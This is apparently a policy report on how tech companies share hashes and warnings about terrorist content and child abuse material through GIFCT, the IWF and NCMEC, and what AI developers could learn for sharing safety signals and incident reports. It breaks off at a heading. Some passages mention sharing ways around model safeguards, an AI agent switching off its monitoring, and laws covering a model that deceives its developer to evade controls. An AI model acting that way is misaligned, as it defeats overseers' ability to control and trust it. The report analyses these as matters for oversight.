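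In its 2024 annual report, GIFCT said that, in line with the group's findings, it was working to understand and remove barriers to giving feedback and using other functions. It didn't list the barriers, but its earlier publications suggest some. One may be the judgement that labelling requires. The Buffalo attacker's manifesto, for example, both glorifies terrorism and tries to recruit people, so two reviewers could reasonably label it differently, even within one company. Another may be technical effort, since Thorley said in 2023 that GIFCT was spending money to make the database easier to connect to and its full range of features easier to use.

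Incentives probably matter as well. Most hashes have a label for the type of content, which members normally attach when they submit the hash. In 2022 GIFCT added an optional label for ideology, but only 0.05% of hashes had one by the time of that year's report. Feedback is also optional, and companies give it after they have decided what to do with a match, so it mainly helps other companies.

START's recommendations were meant to make the database more transparent and accurate, and in February GIFCT (2025) promised to implement them during the year. Little had visibly changed by the end of the year. Feedback still covered about 2% of hashes, and the share labeled by content type had risen only from 91% to 92%. GIFCT's annual report for 2025 still linked to a taxonomy published in December 2022, and its account of hash sharing didn't list which recommendations GIFCT had adopted. GIFCT planned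 another group for 2026, the Signals Community of Practice, to ask members what they needed from signal sharing and how to refine the database.

### Lists that trained analysts check

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has its own trained analysts assess each item before the hash goes on the list, instead of leaving the decision to the company that found the material. In 2025 they assessed 514,831 images and videos, about three in five of which were new. A company that uses the IWF's list relies on one group of specialists applying one standard, while a GIFCT member relies on the reviewers of many different companies.

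The IWF's analysts reviewed more images and videos in one year than GIFCT has distinct items in its database. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that size alone wouldn't stop GIFCT from checking terrorist content centrally. Two other obstacles are probably more serious. GIFCT doesn't hold the content that its members hash, so it would have to obtain it first. Terrorist material also tends to need more context to assess than CSAM, because the same footage can be propaganda in one post and evidence of a crime in another.

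Central checking of terrorist content exists on a smaller scale. Tech Against Terrorism, a United Nations-backed initiative that works with technology companies, keeps its own hash list. Its *understanding hash list sizes* describes verifying entries through a mixture of manual review and automated classification. It also reports that counter-terrorism lists remain small compared with CSAM lists, which often contain millions of hashes, and attributes this to difficulties particular to terrorist content.

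NCMEC has gone further and paid for an outside audit of its CSAM hash list. According to NCMEC, the outsourcing company Concentrix carried out the audit in 2023 and confirmed that 99.99% of the images and videos it reviewed were CSAM. This is much better evidence than GIFCT's exercise, because the people checking the entries had not made them. An error rate of one in 10,000 would still leave about 100 wrong entries in a list of a million. The audit also covered only the list's contents, so it doesn't show how often matching software mistakes a harmless picture for a listed one.

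US law defines CSAM, so outside auditors had a fairly clear question to answer. An auditor of GIFCT's database could check whether each item fits the taxonomy, but would often have to make fine judgements on which GIFCT's members disagree.

### Checking and withdrawing AI signals

Some signals AI developers share are easier to check than a hash. If one developer describes a way around its model's safeguards, another can try it on its own model without seeing the first developer's logs or trusting its reviewers. A failed attempt wouldn't prove the report wrong, since the two models may have different weaknesses, but the second developer would at least know whether its own model needed fixing.

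A warning about a person is much harder to verify. Suppose a developer tells its competitors that a customer has been trying to make a biological weapon. The competitors can't see the conversation, and the customer may be a vaccine researcher. If they all close the customer's accounts, one reviewer's mistake could shut the customer out of every major AI service. GIFCT's approach, which lets one member add an entry on its own judgement, seems unsuitable here. AI companies would need something closer to the IWF's approach, with a trained person outside the reporting company examining the evidence before others act on it.

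Such a check would take time, and the reporting company would need a lawful way to show the conversation to the reviewer. In an emergency, the shared body could send the warning immediately, marked as unchecked, and ask members to watch the account but not close it until the review was complete.

The sender's status can also affect how carefully companies check a signal. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* cites Ireland's central bank, a "trusted flagger" under European Union law. Platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content, such as scams, and deal with them without undue delay. A shared AI body might want similar priority for warnings from a government laboratory. Priority is useful when a warning is correct, but it also leaves less time to find errors.

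When a GIFCT member removes a bad hash, other members see the change the next time they access the database. That can prevent further matches, but it doesn't restore posts that companies have already taken down or accounts they have closed. An AI body could record which companies received each shared signal, notify all of them when it withdraws one, and ask them to reconsider any action they took because of it.

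Developers may also train classifiers on shared examples. Removing a wrong example from the shared list would not change a classifier trained on it until the developer retrained it. The withdrawal notice would therefore have to reach the people who manage training data as well as those who review accounts.

Any such correction depends on someone still having the evidence. GIFCT has a good reason to keep a hash after the original content is gone, because people keep uploading the same videos for years. That reason doesn't apply to a warning about a customer, so the shared body could have the warning expire when the reporting company deletes the conversation behind it, unless a reviewer has found new evidence by then.

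## How members agree on what counts as harmful

Companies that match CSAM have an advantage over GIFCT's members, because criminal law already defines most of the material they are looking for. Terrorism has dozens of legal definitions and none that every country accepts, so GIFCT had to work out its own criteria. AI developers would have to do the same for most of the harms they want to warn each other about.

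### Severity grades for child abuse images

US federal law lists the acts that count as sexually explicit conduct, from intercourse to the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals (quoted by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group). The Tech Coalition has turned the law into a grid of four grades, which many companies use when they report to NCMEC. Each grade combines a letter for the child's apparent age (A for a child who hasn't reached puberty, B for an older minor) with a number for the conduct (1 for a sex act, 2 for lascivious exhibition). The grades let NCMEC find A1 reports quickly among a very large number of reports.

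Two companies can apply this grid in much the same way because a reviewer can usually fill in both parts from the picture alone. The reviewer may still have to guess whether someone is 17 or 19. The wording of a grade can also vary. ROOST, which provides open-source moderation tools, describes A2 in its documentation as "non-explicit nudity or sexual posing". That is broader than the Tech Coalition's definition, and a reviewer who relied on it might give an A2 grade to an innocent picture of a toddler in the bath.

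The IWF uses a different scale, based on the categories that guide British judges in sentencing. Its *Severity of Images* defines Category A as penetrative activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal, B as other sexual activity, and C as the remaining indecent images. A sexually posed picture of a young child is A2 on the American grid but Category C in Britain. A company that merged the two lists without converting the grades would confuse some of the worst images with some of the least severe.

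INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting illegal content, has tried to deal with differences between national laws by separating what a picture shows from what the law says about it. According to Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification*, a group of experts studied legislation around the world in 2022 and turned its main features into a common set of labels. Analysts tag each image in a core dataset with these labels. Hotlines and police in each country then classify the same images under their own law, as INHOPE's *What is the Universal Classification Schema* describes. This produces a table for converting between the labels and national laws. INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema* announced the latest revision in June 2025.

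Criminal definitions don't settle every case. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from a British police database and found that a significant proportion were not criminal. Some fell short of the legal threshold, and in others the assessors couldn't be certain that the person was a child. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a new "exploitative" category for such material, to which the IWF assigned more than 72,000 images in just over two months. The category also covers lawful pictures of children whose abuse appears in other images, so a reviewer can't always apply it from the picture alone. The IWF first used the category internally but intends to share it with companies. Keeping these images separate from the criminal ones lets each company decide whether to block them and preserves the meaning of the A to C grades.

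Definitions based on what a picture shows also still work fairly well as technology changes. The IWF grades AI-generated images on the same scale as photographs, and its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the IWF found 4,586 such AI-generated images in 2025.

### From a United Nations list to behavioural labels

*Defining Terrorism* (Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić, 2026) compares 470 definitions from scholars, governments and international organisations. It finds no universally accepted definition, but some elements recur, including violence, political aims and fear. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*, which draws on 82 official definitions, stresses that countries disagree even about the core elements. Both can be true, since an element may appear in most definitions and still be missing from a particular country's law.

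European Union law defines terrorist content. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the definition covers incitement, threats, calls to take part in a terrorist group, and instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances. But GIFCT's members operate worldwide and could not simply adopt one region's law.

GIFCT's founders avoided arguing over what counts as harmful by relying on an existing UN sanctions list. From 2017, members could add an image or video only if they had removed it as terrorist content and it came from a group on a UN Security Council list. GIFCT now identifies this as the 1267 list, which covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State. But GIFCT (2021), a collection of papers on widening the taxonomy, named the broader Consolidated List, which also includes the Taliban.

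The list had a gap, because many attackers belong to no listed group. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers or their accomplices had filmed of their own violence. This allowed the Christchurch video into the database, but the attacker's manifesto was still excluded because he belonged to no listed group and the database took only images and videos. A few months later, a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and cited that manifesto as his inspiration.

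In 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications and web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism to its hash-sharing database. It also stopped using the UN's 1267 sanctions list as the main basis for including material. Its four labels for types of behaviour had previously carried the prefix "UN List". GIFCT now accepts behavioural labels and labels for particular attacks alongside labels for groups on that list.

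| Behavioural label | Share in 2021 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 82.7% | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The 2025 column comes from GIFCT's annual report and gives shares of the hashes that have a behavioural label. GIFCT published the 2021 figures as shares of the whole database, so the table shows them recalculated without the hashes that had attack labels.

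Glorification is the largest category and probably the hardest to judge. GIFCT defined it in 2021 as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". A reviewer can see an execution in a video, but has to infer whether the person who made a poster condones one. In a 2021 presentation, the legal scholar evelyn douek criticised the term as unclear and said it covered 72% of the database at the time.

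### The criticism of bias

Critics argued that the UN list had concentrated enforcement on Islamist groups, and a 2021 human rights assessment of GIFCT found this view widespread among the people it consulted. At that time, 93% of the hashes were of content from UN-listed groups. Members could use the database to recognise Islamic State propaganda automatically, but had to find most white supremacist propaganda themselves. Journalists and others who post about Islamist groups for legitimate reasons would also have had more of their posts matched than people who write about the far right.

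GIFCT accepted much of this, acknowledging an "inherent bias" in its list-based approach and presenting the three additions as a careful way to reduce it. On its page about the database, GIFCT also describes the bias as a problem across the counterterrorism field. That description is fair but incomplete, because GIFCT's founders chose whose list to use.

Adding more government lists might have made matters worse. In early 2021, members told GIFCT in interviews that they worried about Western bias and about pressure from undemocratic governments, some of which had put journalists, activists or opposition parties on their terrorist lists. Members also found it hard to tell whether an account belonged to a listed group unless the account's owner said so.

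Judging content by behaviour is also difficult. Members pointed out that bomb-making instructions are legal and normal in forums about military training or fireworks. A label covering all such instructions would take GIFCT far beyond terrorism. *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) proposed sorting material by whether it inspires, argues or instructs, whether it is violent, and whether it comes from a group. GIFCT's additions were more cautious than this scheme, which includes non-violent ideological writing by people outside any group, where companies are most likely to disagree.

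The published figures suggest that the balance has changed slowly. In 2021, material from the far-right attacks in Christchurch and Halle made up 6.6% of the database. At the end of 2025, the 169,310 hashes labelled for Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo made up about 7%. The full far-right share may be higher, because far-right propaganda can also enter under a behavioural label. GIFCT doesn't break those labels down by ideology, so outsiders can't tell how much of the other material comes from Islamist groups.

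The dispute is also relevant to how far cooperation should spread. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, douek describes joint removal of CSAM as the pilot for "content cartels", her term for arrangements between platforms. These arrangements have since expanded to more contested kinds of speech.

### When the same file means different things

A hash identifies a file, but whether the file is acceptable can depend on who posts it and why. A familiar example is a file shown in a news report. A human rights group may keep an execution video because it identifies the killers and could help convict them of a war crime. GIFCT's 2021 papers give the milder example of a terrorist group's logo in a professor's slides.

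Satire is also difficult for a technical reason. Someone who mocks a propaganda poster may change only the caption, and Dalins and colleagues found that added text seldom stops PDQ from matching a picture to the original. The satirical version can therefore match the original's entry, which is labelled "glorification".

Human review helps only if the reviewer can see the context. A social network can look at the rest of an account, but a file-storage service may know almost nothing about the person who uploaded a video. Few GIFCT members require real names, and requiring them would endanger journalists and researchers whom terrorist groups threaten. A file's meaning can also change after a company has labelled it, and members sometimes reconsider hashes because an extremist group has started to use existing content in a new way.

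CSAM rarely raises this problem, because publishing the image would be unlawful even in a news report or an academic's slides. Most AI harms resemble terrorist content more than CSAM in this respect.

### Testing the AI categories

Frontier AI developers broadly agree on which dangers matter most. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offences; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code says each developer should assess these risks in its own models, but it doesn't settle whether a particular conversation belongs in one of the categories. Neither does the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, because its three headings (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) classify information rather than harm.

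A category suits a shared database best if the law defines it, two firms would classify the same case the same way, and the requests it covers have few legitimate uses. None of the main AI categories does well on all three criteria.

| Harm | Legal definition? | Would two firms agree? | Legitimate uses of the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, though purpose often decides | On an open request for a weapon, but less on laboratory questions | Medicine, farming, industry |
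| Cyberattack | Yes, usually access without permission | On known malware, but less on finding weaknesses | Security testing, teaching |
| Loss of human control | No settled one | Probably not yet | Authorised tests and maintenance |
| Fraud | Yes, almost everywhere | Once there is a victim, but seldom from a draft message | Ordinary business letters |
| Influence operations | Only for some activities, such as certain election offences | Rarely without seeing the fake accounts | Campaigning, advertising |

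Weapons are the category of harm that comes closest to having a usable starting list. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of named chemicals are public and familiar to governments. A shared body could begin with requests for help making those chemicals, much as GIFCT began with groups named on the UN list. The schedules would miss a newly invented compound, just as the UN list missed the Christchurch attacker.

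Reviewers can easily disagree about whether a biology question is harmful. Suppose a user asks how laboratories grow a certain animal virus in large amounts and keep it stable in storage. A company that makes veterinary vaccines needs to know both, and so would someone who planned to use the virus as a weapon. One AI developer gets the question from a university account with months of related work, so its reviewer closes the case. Another gets the same question from a new account with no history, and its reviewer labels it an attempt to make a biological weapon. Both decisions may be reasonable given the evidence each reviewer had. If the second developer shares only its label, the first can't tell whether the second reviewer had better evidence or just less context.

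In cybersecurity, the missing fact is usually whether the user has permission to test the system. A user might give a model the code of a web application and ask it to find a weakness, then to write a program that proves the weakness is real. Security testers do this for clients every day, but a criminal with a stolen copy of the code could make the same request. The tester's permission is in a contract that the AI developer will probably never see. Members can more easily agree that a request is harmful if the user names a hospital's live system and asks how to hide the intrusion from its staff.

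Evidence of fraud and influence operations is split between companies. The AI developer sees someone drafting a letter or a political post, while a bank sees the stolen money or a social network sees the hundreds of fake accounts. Loss of control is different because the suspicious behavior is the model's own. An AI agent that switches off a monitoring program may be evading supervision or following an administrator's instructions. Another developer can't classify the event without knowing what instructions and permissions the agent had.

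### How often reviewers agree

*Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (2022), a study from a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how much AI reviewers might disagree. Two people labelled behaviours in messages connected with child exploitation. The study measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 for controlling behaviour to 0.89 for challenges. For messages about coordination, a trained model agreed with one of the people slightly more closely than the two people agreed with each other (0.71 against 0.66).

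Separate companies may agree much less. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared three firms that tell advertisers which news articles are "unsafe" to appear beside. The firms disagreed on 41.57% of the articles that all three rated. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.35. Different levels of strictness don't fully explain the disagreement. Integral Ad Science called articles unsafe most often and Oracle least often, yet Oracle rejected 21 articles that Integral Ad Science passed.

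Correcting agreement scores for chance would matter even more for AI, since nearly all conversations are harmless. If two reviewers each marked 1% of conversations as dangerous at random, they would still agree about 98% of the time. A shared AI body that reported only the raw percentage could therefore make unreliable labels look reliable. Before members act on each other's labels, the body could give reviewers at several developers the same invented conversations and publish the chance-corrected score for each category.

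### Recording what happened

Companies could use INHOPE's approach to share cases on which they disagree. Along with the label "biological weapon", a developer could record the subject of the request, how detailed it was, what the user said about its purpose, whether the model answered and whether a specialist had reviewed the case. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, similarly covers details such as the type of harm, its severity and who suffered it.

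Another technique from cybersecurity is to use several taxonomies at once and label each term with the one it comes from. MISP, an open-source system for sharing threat information, does this with tags. *MISP taxonomy format* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a public collection of such taxonomies. If AI developers labelled their warnings this way, a recipient would know whose definition of "cyberattack" a warning used and could apply its own to the recorded facts. That would suit a company with specialists in biology and security better than a small one with nobody able to judge the facts.

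## How platforms report to a clearinghouse backed by law

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an American online service that finds CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, whereas a GIFCT member can ignore another member's warning. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford University study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), traces this duty to a 1998 law under which companies reported directly to law enforcement. Congress made the CyberTipline the recipient a year later.

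### What a company has to report

A company must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent crime on a fixed list. Until 2024 the list consisted mainly of crimes involving CSAM. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Reporting a CSAM offence that someone seems to be planning is optional.

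According to the text in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, the law requires a company to give only its own contact details and the facts behind the report. The company can choose, at its "sole discretion", whether to add the user's email and IP addresses, the time of the upload, a location, the image and the conversation around it. A report can therefore comply with the law without giving the police any way to find anyone.

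After reporting, the company must keep the material for a year, along with any other reasonably accessible files that may give context. Before the REPORT Act, it had to keep them for 90 days. It may now keep them longer than a year to combat child exploitation.

The penalties apply only to companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report. The maximum fine for a first offence is $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For repeat offences, the limits are $1 million and $850,000 respectively. The REPORT Act raised the limits from $150,000 for a first offence and $300,000 for repeat offences, but they remain small for the largest companies.

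Section 2258B also limits reporting companies' liability for handling and reporting material that it is normally a crime to possess. NCMEC is protected from most legal claims over its CyberTipline work (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The REPORT Act extended protection to NCMEC's contractors and to victims who report images of themselves, unless they act recklessly or commit misconduct. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) reports that cloud companies had been unwilling to work for NCMEC because they feared liability.

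### What NCMEC does with a report

NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect and the child are, then makes the report available to a police force that can investigate. In the United States, that is usually one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces. Federal agencies receive the reports that NCMEC can't link to a location. Most reports go abroad. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of that year's reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories.

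NCMEC's analysts also label files with the type of abuse and the child's estimated age, which helps the police decide what to look at first. They labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Hash matching then identifies the same files in later reports, so analysts can focus on newer material. This saves a lot of work, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos companies sent in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

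In 2025 NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It also sent more than 172,000 notices to companies whose services hosted reported material, and the companies removed the material after an average of 2.6 days.

The law strictly limits whom NCMEC may show a report to, so other companies don't normally see it. They may still benefit from it, because once NCMEC's analysts have reviewed a reported image at least three times and confirmed that it is CSAM, its hash can go on a list that 78 companies were using at the end of 2025.

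### Why the law doesn't make companies search

Section 2258A explicitly does not require companies to monitor their users or scan for abuse. The reason is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. It generally requires the police to get a warrant but doesn't bind private companies acting on their own initiative.

If the government makes a company search for CSAM, however, courts treat the company as a government agent and may exclude the evidence it finds. A law that ordered every service to scan could therefore make offenders harder to convict. Defendants have argued that companies already act for the government because they have to report what they find. Courts have repeatedly rejected this argument, reasoning that companies choose to search because they don't want such material on their services.

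In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC, by contrast, was a governmental entity or agent. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, based the opinion on the functions Congress had given NCMEC, particularly the CyberTipline. NCMEC had opened a reported email and its four attached images, which the court treated as a warrantless search.

The government may repeat a private company's search without a warrant, as long as it goes no further than the company did. If an employee looked at an image before reporting it, NCMEC and the police can look at it too. Courts disagree about images that the company's software matched to a known hash and reported without anyone opening them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open such files. Two other appeals courts had allowed investigators to open them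 without one if the company's staff had previously viewed the image behind the matching hash. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* called on the Supreme Court to settle the question.

Under the stricter rule, a match to a known item can take longer to investigate than something a reviewer has just seen, even though a match is one of the most reliable grounds for a report. Companies have good reasons not to open every match, since they may have too few reviewers and want to spare them from seeing more abuse than necessary. But when a company doesn't record that someone viewed a file, NCMEC doesn't open it, and many police forces will wait for a warrant.

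The case law also makes NCMEC cautious about advising companies. If it told them what to look for or what to include in a report, a court might decide that they were searching on its behalf. Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC explained good reporting in introductory calls but gave companies no written guide to it. Companies often lost this knowledge when the employee who took the call left.

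Some lawyers think Congress could go further and require companies to search. *Internet.gov*, an article in the *California Law Review*, suggests that courts could approve searches by companies acting as government agents. One argument is that users have already given their data to a third party, and another compares scanning to the use of drug-sniffing dogs. Congress hasn't risked such a requirement, and its 2024 amendments left companies free not to search.

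AI incident reporting mostly avoids this problem, because a developer that reports how its own model behaved isn't searching a customer's private messages for the government. But a law that ordered developers to scan conversations for people trying to build weapons would raise the same objection. If a classifier flagged a conversation and no employee read it, the police might need a warrant to read it.

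### What the report totals measure

| Year | Reports to the CyberTipline |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.1 million |
| 2017 | 10.2 million |
| 2020 | 21.8 million |
| 2023 | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million |

These figures are a poor guide to how much abuse takes place. One offender can generate hundreds of reports, and one report can contain many files. A company that looks harder will also report more. Facebook and Instagram made about four-fifths of all company reports in 2023, while Apple made only 267. Grossman and colleagues caution against concluding that Meta's services carry the most CSAM, because Meta may put more effort into finding it.

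The number of reports fell in 2024 partly because NCMEC introduced "bundling", which lets a company combine reports about the same viral content. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, cites NCMEC's warning that the lower total reflects this and other changes in how platforms report, and doesn't mean there was less harm.

Encryption probably contributed as well. Meta began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default in December 2023, so its hash matching could no longer check pictures in those chats. The effect on the number of reports is hard to separate from that of bundling, which began at about the same time. The number of files in reports fell from 105.7 million in 2023 to 61.8 million in 2025, but bundling could explain much of that too if companies stopped sending the same viral file repeatedly. Urgent reports fell much less, from 63,892 to about 53,000, which suggests that most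 of the missing reports were less urgent.

The small increase in 2025 has a different cause. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million, an increase about as large as the increase in the total. The law had only recently begun requiring companies to report enticement, so part of the rise must come from that change. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%, and NCMEC says it is only now getting a more realistic picture of how much trafficking takes place online.

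### Thin reports and the Stanford study

To find out why so many reports led nowhere, Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC employees and 13 people with experience in law enforcement. They also spent three days at NCMEC, where they watched an analyst process reports. Only about a quarter of the people they approached agreed to take part. Nearly all the American officers specialised in crimes against children, so the researchers thought their findings might understate the difficulties. Interviews can't show how common each problem was, but people with different interests described the same ones.

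The main finding was that police couldn't tell from the reports which ones mattered. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single image, but one investigation would find nothing more while the other would uncover a child whom the uploader was still abusing. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from 5% to 7.6%. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% of its 2022 reports led to rescuing a child or helping one who was being blackmailed with sexual images.

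Companies often made the problem worse by leaving out information or sending the wrong kind. One platform at first gave the IP address a user had logged in from, when the police needed the one used to upload the image. The reporting form had no proper field for chat messages, which are often the main evidence of grooming or blackmail.

Reports of memes, meaning illegal images that people share as jokes or out of outrage, wasted a great deal of police time. Companies have to report these images like any other illegal image. The form has a box for suspected memes, but companies often failed to tick it. If nobody at the company had opened the file either, an officer might need a warrant just to learn that the report was about a meme.

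Matches could overwhelm a small company as soon as it started scanning. One company turned on PhotoDNA and in 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to keep its moderators busy for eight months.

Some of this has changed. The longer retention period makes evidence less likely to disappear before the police ask for it. In July 2024 the Tech Coalition published a free guide to CyberTipline reporting, which companies can use without raising concerns about government pressure. The REPORT Act also let NCMEC issue guidelines on recognising trafficking and enticement, which it did that year. In December 2025 Congress required NCMEC to pass on any supplemental data in a report, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, but companies still decide what to include.

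The reports seem to have improved. In 2022, NCMEC considered only 49% of reports actionable. In 2025, it referred 18.8 million reports to the police as containing enough information and classed 4.5 million as informational. Those figures add up to more than the year's total, so they don't give an exact share. Some of the apparent improvement may just reflect bundling, because NCMEC counts reports of viral images as informational.

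In 2025, more than 10% of company reports, over two million, still didn't contain enough information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC couldn't send them to a particular local force. NCMEC now publishes the names of the companies whose reports most often have this fault. Grindr was among the 12 on the latest list, and NCMEC says Grindr's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

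### Laws on reporting AI incidents

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version adopted some of California's key definitions (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

An encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of incident that count in New York:

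- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

California uses much the same list. Its law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only the item on deception covers cases where nobody has yet been hurt, so neither law covers most near misses.

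The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the EU's code of practice adds deadlines that depend on the type of harm. As of early December 2026, Congress had not created a similar federal duty, and the bills to set up a regulator in the Commerce Department were still proposals. If Congress creates such a duty, New York's regulator can accept the federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

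| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do other companies learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline | Online services | Knowledge of an apparent crime on the list | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC, then the police | Sometimes, through a hash |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement if the danger is imminent | Only through an anonymised annual report |
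| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Perhaps through its annual reports |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine channel |
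| US federal law | No duty yet | – | – | – | – |

None of the AI laws gives other developers a regular way to learn what went wrong. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. State legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says it will be anonymised. A yearly summary would come too late to help a developer whose model had the same weakness.

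It also isn't clear what the authorities will do with the reports, and Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists this among the law's open questions. A report to the CyberTipline goes to police officers who know how to investigate the crime. The Office of Emergency Services may receive a report about a model that deceived its developer, and would need staff who understand what that means.

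### What legal force can and can't do

A reporting law covers companies that would never join a voluntary body or that leave one. X could leave GIFCT in 2025, but it still has to report the CSAM it finds. Just over 300 companies reported to the CyberTipline that year, about five times as many as belong to the Tech Coalition.

Congress can also permit disclosures that would otherwise be illegal. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services from revealing the contents of users' messages to the government or to other companies, but it makes an exception for reports to NCMEC. A voluntary body can't give its members such permission. It also can't get a warrant or arrest anyone, so it may be able to do little when the danger comes from a particular person.

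A reporting duty does little about a company that doesn't look for problems. Services that never scan for CSAM find less of it to report, and an AI developer that barely monitors its models would likewise miss incidents that a more careful competitor would have to disclose. If the authorities punished developers for what their reports revealed, developers would have even less reason to monitor.

The CyberTipline's experience suggests that AI laws should require useful details from the start. A thin report takes a company little effort to send, but an officer has to spend time on it while a child in another case may be waiting for help. AI regulators are unlikely to receive millions of reports under the present definitions, but each report could still be too thin to use. Both states ask for the same four things, according to the legal publishers Counsel Stack and IRMI: the date, the reason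 the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could provide all four without explaining how the failure occurred or whether a fix had worked.

Legislators have more freedom to correct this than they do with CSAM, because asking a developer about its own model is much less likely to make the developer a government agent. They could require a technical description of the failure and let the regulator send it promptly to other developers without naming the company that reported it. NCMEC similarly takes hashes from confidential reports and gives them to companies that know nothing else about the cases.

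## How companies alert one another during a live incident

Police may take weeks to act on a CyberTipline report, but when an attacker broadcasts a killing, copies can reach dozens of platforms within hours. Companies therefore need a faster way to warn each other, and GIFCT built one after the Christchurch attack of March 2019.

### Christchurch and the first protocol

The gunman streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a statement by one of Facebook's senior lawyers, says the broadcast had fewer than 200 views and no user reports while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. The original had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it, within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

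Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, so nearly 300,000 may have appeared on the site first. (Ofcom, the British regulator, later described the 1.2 million as additional to the 1.5 million, but Facebook's statement included them in that total.) Facebook had hashed the original video, but screen recordings were harder to detect, so it began matching the audio as well.

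YouTube removed tens of thousands of copies and closed hundreds of accounts. At times users uploaded a new copy every second, according to 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019). Both companies' figures cover only the copies they caught, so they don't show how many stayed up.

Facebook also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video through GIFCT's database, along with web addresses. GIFCT's members could therefore already share copies through the database in an emergency, but they had no standard procedure for declaring one, so they created the Content Incident Protocol.

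GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) gives four conditions for activating the protocol:

- a terrorist or mass-violence attack was under way
- the attacker or an accomplice had streamed or recorded it
- the video showed murder or attempted murder
- the video was on a member's platform, or so widely available that it would inevitably spread there.

Someone following the news and watching the video could check all four quite quickly. In 2021 GIFCT added two lower levels, one for photographs, audio and text produced by the attacker and one for attacks whose online element was still unclear.

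### The 2025 framework

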